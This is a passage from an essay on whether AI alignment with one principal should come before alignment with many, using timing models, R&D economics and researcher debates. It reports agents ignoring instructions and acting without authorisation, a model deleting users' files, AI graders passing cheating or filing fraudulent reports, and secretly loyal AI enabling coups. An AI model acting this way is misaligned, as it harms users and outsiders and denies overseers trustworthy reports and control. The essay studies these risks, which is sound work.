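In the third model, each problem has its own team. The single-principal problem takes six years and the multi-principal problem takes seven, but only the last two of those seven years need the single-principal solution. In the building example, the multi-principal team might spend the first five years finding out what residents want, comparing voting rules and testing them in simulations, and the last two putting the results into a reliable assistant. In ten years, AI becomes so powerful that further work would come too late.

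| When the multi-principal team starts | When both problems are solved |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Year 8 |
| After three years | Year 10 |
| After six years, once the other team has finished | Year 13 |

Every schedule follows the order of dependence, but finishing the first problem before starting the second misses the deadline by three years. The single-principal team can have a head start of up to three years.

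The weak point is the assumption that each problem has its own team. If two teams together could solve any problem in half the time, they could spend three years on Marta's assistant and then three and a half on the building's, finishing in 6.5 years, sooner than if the work on the two had overlapped. Overlapping is faster only if doubling the number of people speeds up the work by a factor of less than about 1.6.

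Whether all effort should go to the first problem depends on how much of the work has to happen in a fixed order. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) imagines that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at the same time. The other 100 come in four pieces, each taking 25 consecutive years. If the AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, no matter how many researchers join. Soares was arguing against research that speeds up AI in return for a little progress on alignment, and was not comparing one principal with many.

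Applied to that comparison, the example gives a reason to start the longest chain of work early, but not to put everybody on it. If aligning Marta's assistant takes 25 years of thought that only a few people can usefully do, everyone else may as well work on something different. The multi-principal problem could also contain a long chain, since researchers are still unsure what alignment with several people should mean.

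Readers of the essay disputed how much alignment work is like this. One pointed out that the essay's examples of slow progress come from mathematics and theory, while engineering has often sped up in wartime, when more people worked on it. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord also counts what he calls serial depth as a reason to start early, but says it is the factor he is least certain of. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

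Nobody knows the deadline either. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, and a median date of 2038. On those figures, a plan that takes 13 years has slightly less than an even chance of finishing in time, and a plan that takes eight years has a 50% to 80% chance. A project that takes five years keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more to produce results.

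### When early work goes to waste

Strict sequencing makes sense if the multi-principal team would have to throw away whatever it did before the single-principal solution arrived. Let w be the share of its five early years that it has to repeat. Overlapping then takes

8 + 5w years

The plan still meets the ten-year deadline if two-fifths of the early work is useless. If all of it is useless, the plan takes 13 years, the same as working in sequence, and the lab has paid for five years of useless work.

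Ord gives a reason to expect a high w. People see distant problems less clearly than near ones, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, do what others would have done anyway, or do by hand what a later tool would have made easy. He thinks it is quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If only a tenth of the multi-principal team's early work remained useful, overlapping would take 12.5 years and miss the deadline.

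Ord advises using the early years to build up skills, money and people, and to find out which direction is right. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. For multi-principal alignment, that could mean training a few people to understand both language models and voting theory. Ord also allows for some early research to find out which parts of a problem deserve attention.

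That advice assumed plenty of time. In 2014 Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He now expects AI to transform the world much sooner, which weakens the case for waiting until the problem is clearer.

Engineers who manage product development have studied the same trade-off. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997), which uses pagers and car doors as examples, warns that careless overlapping can raise costs and lower quality. *Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline*, by Joglekar, Yassine and colleagues, models two tasks that share a fixed budget and depend on each other for information. Progress on either task undoes part of the other, and the manager chooses how long to run each alone. The tasks are best done in sequence if both go faster alone, and together if both go faster side by side. In an example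 based on a software company, the website team and the team for the older system behind it each expected to do better alone, so the best plan under the model was to work in sequence.

In that model, rework can go in both directions, and the same may be true of alignment. A lab that builds Marta's assistant around one fixed utility function may have to rebuild it for people like Alice and Bob, who disagree about the facts. If so, working in sequence would take longer than 13 years.

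### When the first result changes the second problem

Early work might be useful, but only if the lab guesses correctly what the single-principal solution will look like. Suppose that solution could take four equally likely forms, each calling for different work on the building. A team that prepares for one form has a one in four chance of finishing in eight years, and otherwise takes 13. A lab could instead hire four teams, one for each form, and be sure of finishing in eight years, but 15 of their 20 early team-years would be wasted.

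The economist Richard Nelson analysed this kind of gamble for the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out the example from Nelson's 1961 article. A prototype of a fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the design costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, which is to build one prototype at a time and try again, up to three times, if the design is poor.

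| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Developing two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than developing one, because the second often keeps the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Developing them one after another is cheaper still, but slower. The best choice depends on how much delay matters, and Scherer concludes that the more valuable the result, the stronger the case for working in parallel. The Manhattan Project began with five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four of them into production.

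*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel work when the advance sought is large, it is very unclear which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Nelson's prototypes are rival solutions to one problem, whereas the lab needs both the assistant for Marta and the one for the building, which solve different problems. His reasoning therefore applies only to the choice between preparing for several possible single-principal solutions and waiting to see which one arrives. Early multi-principal research may meet Nelson's conditions, since a small team can test voting rules in a simulated building for far less than it costs to train a leading model.

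Scherer notes that learning strengthens the case for working in sequence when finishing one project improves the odds of the next, and the case for parallel work when projects help each other along the way. There are also schedules in between. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the goal is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The best plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, so some work begins immediately but most comes later.

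### When later researchers will be much better

Perhaps the best case for strict sequencing is that solving the single-principal problem would produce AIs that reliably do what their developers want, and these AIs could then research the multi-principal problem. Suppose they arrive at year six of the third model and work ten times as fast as people. They would solve the whole multi-principal problem in 0.7 years, so working in sequence would take 6.7 years. Overlapping the work would take 6.2 years, so five years of human effort on the multi-principal problem would save six months.

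AI agents have already done well at research on some alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small language models, including deception and flattery, and measured the results on standard tests. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers also contributed ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

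The comparison somewhat favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas. The tests also gave the agents a clear score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. None of the ten faults was a failure to weigh several people's conflicting wishes.

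*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that kind of research may be hard to hand over to AI. Some tasks have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging the results. If developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of one model may also share these mistakes. The paper is about judging whether the next AI system is safe, which is a problem even with one principal. But working out how an assistant can treat forty households fairly also seems to lack a clear standard of success.

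How much early human work matters depends on how it combines with later AI work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two possibilities. If the contributions add up, one unit of human work followed by a hundred units of AI work makes 101, and the early unit hardly counts. If AI multiplies what people already understand, because people have to direct and judge its research, then doubling that understanding doubles the final result. One reader replied that it would be more useful to work on ways of supervising AI safely, which would speed up research on every problem. They also recommended working early on problems that AI will find hard to speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy. Multi-principal alignment includes both conceptual and policy questions.

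*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) makes a related case for starting work that people won't have time to finish, because even a half-finished theory can help later AI researchers choose what to work on. Critics replied that the same hours might do more good on urgent problems, and that a mistaken theory could send the AIs in the wrong direction. If the second objection is right, early work could be worse than useless. The third model leaves out this possibility because, in that model, wasted work only loses time.

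Some work also takes years however clever the researchers are. One reader of that essay gives the example of research on ageing, which needs data from many years of people's lives, so it helps to start collecting the data before AI can analyse it. In the building, suppose four of the seven years of multi-principal work are spent observing how residents get on with a set of rules over four winters. AI could do the other three years' work in 0.3 years, but the observation would still take four years. Working in sequence would then take 10.3 years and miss the deadline after all.

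Funders face a similar question about when to spend their money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this question for work on advanced AI safety. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. The model covers AI safety as a whole, not how to divide money between work on aligning AI with one principal and work on aligning it with many.

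One commenter on Soares's essay would leave nearly all the work of building an ideal future until the acute danger from AI has passed. This plan works only if the postponed questions are still open by then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an extreme example in which they might not be. The first group to settle other star systems might be able to hold them indefinitely, so any agreement to share them would have to come well beforehand. The residents could face the same problem on a smaller scale if the landlord signs a ten-year contract for an assistant that answers only to him.

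## What does the evidence say about where effort should go now?

How a lab should divide its effort depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as v, the value of solving only the single-principal problem. Several researchers argued about these quantities in 2020, when Critch published his essay ranking research fields, but they had to rely mostly on judgment. Companies have since deployed AI agents, which has made some of the disagreements easier to check.

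### Critch's case for the neglected problem

Critch gave ten research fields marks out of ten for how much they help to prevent AI from causing human extinction or anything morally as bad. He also marked how neglected each field was in 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the marks "entirely subjective". These are six of the ten:

| Field | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
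|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | One human, one AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | One human, one AI | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No humans, many AIs | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness | Many humans, one AI | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Many humans, one AI | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Many humans, many AIs | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning, in which AI systems learn what people want, a 1 for helpfulness. He gave computational social choice, which develops algorithms for group decisions, a 7. His main reason is that companies will pay for preference learning whatever safety researchers do, because advertisers have always wanted to know what people want. He expects companies to use it to model customers just well enough to sell them things.

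His scores don't simply favor many principals over one, though. Interpretability, which helps people understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, also starts with one human and one AI, and he scores it above social choice. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2, because he expects companies to use it mainly to run fleets of machines that interact quickly and might endanger people.

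Critch also calls work on one human and one AI "a good first step" towards understanding many of each. But he fears that alignment researchers are repeating an old mistake by leaving the many-person problem for somebody to solve later. For years, most AI researchers built more capable systems and assumed that somebody would later work out how to use them safely.

As in his survey with Krueger, Critch expects little time between the two problems, because companies will be under strong pressure to sell very capable AI that serves individual customers. Many people and firms will then have such systems, and too much will happen too quickly for anyone to follow. Society will need algorithms that hold other algorithms to account, and somebody has to design them in advance. Critch admits that companies might keep the technology to themselves instead, in which case this argument fails.

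Early research could also make regulation easier. Suppose the council wants to require that any assistant in a shared building divide the heating fairly. The supplier can say this is impossible if a fair method is ten years of research away, but that excuse is much weaker if researchers have already published one that works. The research could matter even if no supplier would have used it voluntarily.

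### Does better alignment only bring release forward?

Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. They expect research on one human and one AI to help later research on many of each. But a breakthrough that helps this research could also harm the world, by leading several companies to release AI systems for individual customers at the same time. Many people and many AIs would then be interacting in ways the designers had not planned for. Critch and Krueger add that people usually learn from products released too early, but cannot learn from an error that kills everyone.

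How much harm this does depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Critch and Christiano disagreed about this while discussing research on robustness, which aims to keep AI systems working in unfamiliar conditions. Critch assumed that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought a company might weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

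In a made-up example, reliability and speed both start at 50 points, and speed improves by 5 points a year. Extra research raises reliability's yearly improvement from 5 points to 10.

| Company's rule | Yearly gain in reliability | Release | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release when reliability reaches 90 | 5 | Year 8 | 90 |
| | 10 | Year 4 | 90 |
| Release when reliability plus speed reaches 150 | 5 | Year 5 | 75 |
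| | 10 | Year 3.3 | 83 |

The research leads to an earlier release under both rules, but under Christiano's rule it also makes the released system safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he could treat it as the only factor.

OpenAI's recent behaviour gives some support to both Critch and Christiano. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The company had paused training of one model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run while it added safeguards. Reliability was limiting the pace of development, much as Critch assumed, though this was a decision about training rather than release. But the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in an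 incident database, reports that a released model deleted users' files without their consent. OpenAI had warned of possible risks beforehand. Releasing a model with such a warning means accepting some unreliability in return for something else, as Christiano suggested.

Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, says that companies use almost every advance in making AI do what people want to ship products sooner. That is plausible, since customers pay for AI that does what they ask. It is much less clear that earlier release is bad. Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public start dealing with AI. He also mentions the argument that a long delay would let computing power pile up, which might make AI improve more abruptly afterwards.

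### Christiano's replies and Kosoy's three outcomes

Christiano defended alignment research with a short argument. AI systems may come to pursue things that nobody wants, and this could be disastrous if they are much more competent than people. Such an outcome is less likely if designers can better control what their systems try to do. He asked Critch which step was wrong.

Critch had also worried that using aligned AI to make the world safer would amount to one group taking over the world. Christiano opposed any such plan, but pointed out that aligned AI could instead help people negotiate and draft agreements, and understand and improve their institutions. He considered better institutions one of the most important goals, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to work on them.

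Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to get what they want doesn't necessarily make society healthier. Brilliant advocates would help the nurse and the family with schoolchildren settle their laundry dispute quickly if both sides wanted a settlement, but might prolong it for years if each side hoped to win.

To show what was at stake, Kosoy imagined three outcomes, which depend on whether alignment with single users and alignment with society as a whole keep up with AI's growing abilities.

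| Outcome | Alignment with single users | Alignment with society | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls behind | Falls behind | AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing of value to people |
| B | Keeps up | Falls behind | A minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war |
| C | Keeps up | Keeps up | A good future for everyone |

Kosoy thought that C was best and A probably worst, though B could conceivably be worse than A. Which problem deserves more work then depends on four things:

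- how fast each kind of alignment would progress without extra effort
- how hard each one is
- how far progress on one depends on the other
- how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite

Kosoy was not convinced that alignment with society should be the main focus, and wanted more detailed arguments about these four.

Christiano raised a different problem, which was how technical research would prevent outcome B at all. A small group that gains power because its AI is ahead may have no reason to use a method for sharing that power. Kosoy thought that if AI amplifies existing differences in wealth and power, only regulation could produce outcome C. Research might still help by giving regulators a workable method to require. The value of multi-principal research therefore depends partly on politics, whereas a company has its own reasons to want AI that obeys it.

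### How reliably do AI systems serve one principal?

AI companies have not yet learned to make agents do what they want. If they had, the case for moving effort elsewhere would be strong. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

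In some of these cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether an action was permitted or ethical and then went ahead, so misunderstanding alone does not explain its behavior. OpenAI's automated checks were also unreliable. One AI grader marked some of a misbehaving agent's answers as correct, and another tried to submit fraudulent reports. This matters because graders influence what a model learns to do. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks training probably rewarded cheating that the scoring program failed to detect.

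Nineteen cases don't establish a failure rate, because we don't know how many tasks OpenAI's agents completed without incident. They don't show a trend either, because OpenAI published its first reports under its current disclosure framework only in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). But agents perform so many operations that even a very low failure rate could be too high. Critch calculates that to be just 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid catastrophe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each, which allows roughly one failure in 1.7 million. Few of the operations that agents perform today could cause a catastrophe, but more will be able to as companies give agents more to do.

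Ordinary users also meet failures that are harder to spot than a deleted file. OpenAI has used AI judges to search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and to assess whether the model had done anything to cause it. A company has to look for problems this way when its pre-release tests have missed some.

Researchers still disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. In one online discussion, a participant who doubted current methods asked whether a leading lab could build an AI that stopped everybody else from building very powerful AI until 2125, changed as little as possible in the meantime, and then shut itself down. This participant thought humanity was nowhere near being able to do so. Another put the chance below even, but considered the test harder than the real task, in which each generation of AI only has to be trustworthy enough to help with the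 next. A third gave such a lab about a 95% chance of getting the alignment right, and was more worried about oligarchy.

There is therefore strong evidence that single-principal alignment remains unsolved for agents that act on their own, but only weak evidence about how long that will last. Several of OpenAI's cases also support Christiano's direct argument. They involved other people's systems or property, so an agent that reliably did what OpenAI wanted would have spared outsiders too.

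Obedience does not always protect outsiders, however. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network by increasing political polarisation. Mark finds out and does nothing. The system is already doing what he wants, so making it more obedient to him would not reduce the polarisation.

### Will commercial incentives be enough?

Critch's argument holds only if companies do enough work on single-principal alignment, soon enough. His co-author Krueger disagrees with him on this point and expects commercial incentives to fall short. Nisan, the commenter who proposed the contract-drafting agent, would accept Critch's view only if a product that passed a company's own review and avoided immediate lawsuits were also safe enough not to end the world.

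In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger explains the problem with what he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to release an AI system that hardly works. As its alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable while still untrustworthy, which gives the company a strong reason to release it. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. But the owner faces only a one in a million chance of death, and might well accept it for a billion dollars.

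The recent evidence is mixed. Altman also told Heath that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and to systems for monitoring its models. But OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the company dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups while preparing to go public. Those groups may do the job just as well, so the reorganization is only weak evidence of neglect.

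Critch was clearly right that companies would pay for this research. There is moderate evidence that the market alone does not produce enough of it, since agents with serious known faults were already in use when OpenAI shifted its resources. Companies have more reason to fix faults that customers notice than to look for a rare fault that might do enormous damage in five years, so work on such rare faults can be neglected even within a well-funded field.

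### How bad is AI that serves only a few?

In the talk, Krueger asks what would happen if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. He doubts that today's laws and customs would still work, because people would exploit weaknesses that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. He then asks what would happen if only Sam Altman woke up that much smarter. He argues that alignment with users might lead to something like anarchy, and alignment with developers to an extreme concentration of power. He acknowledges that society might adapt if the change were gradual.

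*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the concentration of power in more detail. Anyone who has seized a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did their jobs and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. The systems might be openly loyal to the leader, or a developer might have given them a secret loyalty. Either would be a success for single-principal alignment from the leader's point of view. The same thing could happen on a small scale in Marta's building. A landlord who wants to freeze out a tenant today has to ask the caretaker to turn off the heating, and the caretaker may refuse.

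*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, describes a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. People in general could lose their influence even if every firm that replaces its staff is acting sensibly and every AI is doing just what its owner asks.

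Both works rely on reasoning about events that have not happened yet. History supports the premise that rulers need cooperation, but it doesn't show how likely an AI-enabled coup is, or whether voters would stop the slower decline. So there is good reason to think outcome B could be terrible, and v therefore low or even negative, but very little evidence about how likely that is.

Outcome A could be terrible too. One reader of Critch's 2024 essay thought almost no human misuse of AI could be worse than an AI completely out of control, but also expected most futures with controllable AI to end with humanity nearly extinct and a few people ruling the rest. Someone who believes both has a reason to work on either problem.

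Published estimates don't settle the comparison. In 2020 Shah estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its designers intend, assuming nobody concerned with the long-term future worked to prevent it. He had heard other estimates ranging from below 1% to 80%. He was inclined to give a similar figure for dangers that arise from many people and AIs interacting, because governments and regulators already work against those. Critch thought such dangers were considerably more likely to cause extinction.

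### Who is working on what?

Shah also estimated that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk, put 10 to 100 times as much effort into making AI do what its designers intend as into governance and problems involving many parties. The gap was wider still among people with technical skills.

A gap of that size matters if returns diminish. If each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of progress, one more researcher achieves ten times as much in a field of 100 people as in a field of 1,000. The larger field would then be the better choice for a newcomer only if its work were more than ten times as valuable for the same amount of progress, or more than ten times easier.

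Shah thought that making AI do what its designers intend was probably the easier problem, because it is technical and researchers understand it fairly well. The problems that arise among many people and AIs are vague and may need new laws more than new algorithms. He was still unsure which to recommend to somebody with technical skills.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. They found few or none on the safety of many interacting AI systems, and did not expect the companies' incentive to study it to grow much. This supports Critch's prediction about what companies would neglect, though a paper about many AIs need not be about many principals.

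The many-person problem gets more attention outside the leading AI companies than it did in 2020. The Habermas Machine, generative social choice and the work on voting rules hidden in reward models have all appeared since then, and economists and lawyers have studied conflicts of interest for much longer. There is fairly good evidence that the leading companies neglect the problem, but the evidence that the whole world does is weaker and depends on how much of economics, law and political science one counts as work on it.

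A funder can also learn little from a field's name about what its results will do. In his 2024 essay, Critch argues that whether a technical advance in AI safety is good for humanity always depends on who uses it. A method that makes AI more obedient also helps a user who asks it to build something dangerous. Researchers therefore need what he calls a social model, an idea of who will receive their results and how those people will use them. One reader objected that more obedience could still help on average, if accidents are a bigger danger than obedience to the wrong people. That may be right, but it is itself a social model, and a funder can ask what supports it.

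Thinking about users in this way can also identify work that helps with both problems. A reliable method for finding hidden goals in an AI system would help a company find out whether its own agents are deceiving it. An independent inspector could use the same method to find out whether the systems in a government department are secretly loyal to one minister.

### Can AI researchers take over the many-person problem?

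AI already does a good deal of research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic has an interest in the answer and based the estimate on its own models' ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even so, the estimate makes it much more plausible than it was in 2020 that AI will do most of the work on any problem people leave for later.

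*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) argues that many problems can be left to more capable AI, but not those where its help would come too late. Preventing a small group from seizing power is an obvious example, because the group could act before that help arrives. Questions about how to divide things fairly can wait longer, provided nobody settles them by force in the meantime.

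Critch called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who had not studied them would be unable to check the answers. Suppose an assistant recommends a voting rule for the building and tells the residents it is fair. Some rules can pick a different winner when several versions of one option are on the ballot, but if none of the residents knows this, they may not think to test for it. A few people who understand the subject could check a great deal of AI research, which is another reason to follow Ord's advice to train people early.

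The checking matters more if the AIs doing the research are unreliable. OpenAI's graders show that an AI judge can miss bad behaviour or behave badly itself. Now that AI agents have reduced known faults in small models, there is strong evidence that AI can speed up research whose results are easy to test, but little evidence that people can trust it with questions where they disagree about what counts as a good answer.

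Competition may also leave little time for checking. Krueger notes that an organisation now takes weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do, whereas an AI system that acted on its own results might take milliseconds. He expects keeping people involved to become an enormous disadvantage, so a company that insisted on it could fall far behind one that did not.

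## Which of the three claims does the argument need?

The evidence on where effort should go is patchy, so it matters how much an argument for "one principal first" has to prove. People draw at least three conclusions from such arguments: that single-principal research is relevant to the multi-principal problem, that it deserves priority, and that multi-principal research can wait. The strategic claim combines the last two. The first is much weaker, and someone can accept it while rejecting both of the others.

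### Relevance needs some carry-over

The argument for relevance can be very short:

1. Something that researchers learn or build while working on single-principal alignment would help with multi-principal alignment.
2. Research that would help with a problem is relevant to it.
3. So single-principal research is relevant to the multi-principal problem.

One example is enough to support premise 1. If a lab learns to stop Marta's assistant from sending the wrong command to her thermostat, the fix will probably work on the shared boiler too. The lab doesn't have to finish Marta's assistant first, and the premise would still be true if work on the building also helped Marta.

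Critch and Krueger organised their survey with this kind of carry-over in mind, and they discuss each research direction under the simplest case it helps with. A method in the chapter on one human and one AI may therefore be just as useful for forty households.

Not everything carries over from one principal to many. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI agents that belong to different people, lists three advantages of having a single principal. The principal can settle any conflict by decree, the agents can trust one another, and all the records stay within one organisation. Marta's heating and shopping assistants can ask her when they disagree, but her assistant and the nurse's have nobody to ask unless the two women have already chosen an arbiter. A lab that had taught its assistants to consult their principal whenever in doubt would still need another solution for disagreements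 between different people's assistants. This limits how much carries over, but work on the one-principal case can be relevant even if only a little does.

The logical claim gives this argument a little support, since a method that makes systems stick to any target would help with both problems. Whether such a method exists, and whether working with one principal is a good way to find it, are empirical questions.

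### Priority needs an estimate of marginal value

To show that single-principal research deserves priority, a defender needs something like this:

1. One more unit of effort would do more good on single-principal alignment than on multi-principal alignment, counting all its effects on both problems.
2. Effort should go where one more unit does the most good.
3. So the next unit of effort should go to single-principal alignment.

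The marginal value of something, which is the value of one more unit, can be low even when its total value is enormous. A fire service matters more than a library, but a town with ten fire stations and no library may do best to build a library. Similarly, a defender can't establish premise 1 just by showing that an uncontrolled AI would be worse than an unfair one. The premise also depends on how many people already work on each problem, how much another person could achieve, and whether the work would bring forward the release of AI that society isn't ready for.

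Christiano gave several reasons of the right kind in a later exchange with Critch. He argued that companies will eventually put a lot of work into making AI do what they want, but that few people were doing it at the time, so each made a large proportional difference. He also argued that fields are hard to expand quickly, which makes early training valuable, and that companies may be content with misaligned systems that keep the board happy and pass the best available audits.

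Critch replied that he didn't want Christiano or other established alignment researchers to switch, but he would steer a similarly talented newcomer towards problems with many people and many AIs. The marginal value of work on a problem can therefore depend on who does it. Some of Christiano's reasons also support early work on the multi-principal problem, since that field is small and hard to expand quickly too.

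None of these reasons requires the engineering claim. If that claim is true, it may lower the value of some multi-principal work, because nobody can finish that work yet. But a defender still has to estimate by how much.

### Waiting also needs delay to be cheap

The conclusion that multi-principal research can wait needs a further premise:

1. One more unit of effort would do more good on single-principal alignment.
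2. Postponing multi-principal research would cost less than the extra single-principal work would gain.
3. So multi-principal research can wait.

If "can wait" covers all multi-principal research, premise 2 has to hold for even the most useful piece of it. Suppose the landlord is about to sign for a heating system that can store only one person's preferences. Nearly all the research on serving forty households might be able to wait, but someone would need to spend an afternoon reading the specification before the landlord signs.

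One defence of waiting to decide how AI should weigh people's wishes divides the future into two cases. If AI gets out of control, the decision won't matter, and if it stays under control, there will be plenty of time to make it. The second case is the weak point, because AI could be under control while its owners are in a hurry.

*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, an online essay, calls for studying what would happen if an AI successfully pursued a proposed target. This work may need a long lead time. For many years, nobody noticed the bargaining flaw that Thomas Cederborg eventually found in coherent extrapolated volition, and according to the essay, there is no particular reason to think that somebody was bound to notice it. That is moderate evidence that such flaws are hard to find. Few people were looking, though, so the delay may be due more to neglect of the question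 than to its difficulty.

Waiting already has some drawbacks, because today's assistants answer to several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which lets legitimate principals correct it or shut it down, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. Even Marta's assistant needs this distinction, because if her former boyfriend uses the intercom to tell it to unlock the door, it must not treat him as a principal. So developers can't postpone every question about whose instructions count, even if they can postpone deciding how to weigh forty households' preferences.

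One can accept priority and reject waiting. One reader of the essay wanted newcomers to study targets, but was not persuaded that existing safety researchers should switch to it. This reader also thought AI assistants couldn't speed the work up very much, because it needed care and contributions from many cultures.

### Priority does not follow from technical order

The strategic claim can be false even if the techniques have to come in a strict order. Arbital leaves the target of fulfilling humanity's idealised wishes to a project's second AI, but recommends that people agree on that target in advance, because agreement is easier before an AI has worked out what the target implies. Alice, Bob and Carol could decide now what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a future AI, and set up checks to hold them to that decision.

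In the building, too, most families might accept a lottery for the eight o'clock laundry slot as fair before anyone draws lots. Afterwards, the winners would have a reason to defend the result and the losers would have a reason to demand another method. So the residents should discuss the lottery early, even if they can't use it until they have an assistant that follows instructions.

The strategic claim can also be true when neither problem technically depends on the other. Suppose the residents can devise and test a fair laundry rota without any progress on the boiler, and engineers can repair the boiler without knowing the rota. But the boiler's controller sometimes fails to shut it down when the landlord commands it, and the boiler could explode this winter. A bad rota would make the nurse lose some sleep. If the only person who could help with either problem has one free day, she should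 spend it on the boiler.

Someone might see OpenAI's reports of agents ignoring instructions as a warning of this kind. That person could reject the engineering claim entirely and still want most researchers to work on single-principal alignment.

### Defending one claim and concluding another

Suppose a supplier tells the residents that alignment has to start with one person, so it won't look into voting rules for now. The nurse objects that the residents will need a voting rule by winter. The supplier answers that an assistant can't reliably carry out the result of a vote if it can't reliably carry out anything. The nurse has to agree, and the supplier takes this as permission to cut research on voting rules from its budget.

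The supplier has defended something close to the logical claim but acted on the strategic one. This is easy to miss because "first" can mean a necessary condition, an earlier date or a higher priority. A bridge has to stand before it can carry traffic, but engineers forecast the traffic before they build the bridge, to decide how many lanes it needs.

A debater can assert a bold claim, retreat to a modest one under criticism, and return to the bold one later. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this kind of argument to a motte-and-bailey castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, and the bailey was the pleasant land around it. People preferred to live in the bailey, but it was hard to defend, so they retreated to the motte during an attack and came back when the attackers gave up.

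Shackel was criticising postmodernist philosophy. In one of his examples, Michel Foucault makes exciting statements about truth and power, but also defines "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements. On that definition, his statements are true but rather dull. Shackel thinks that showing a doctrine works this way is fatal to it. Showing the same of the strategic claim wouldn't be fatal, because that claim may have good evidence of its own. The supplier could have answered the nurse by estimating what each kind of research would achieve before the winter.

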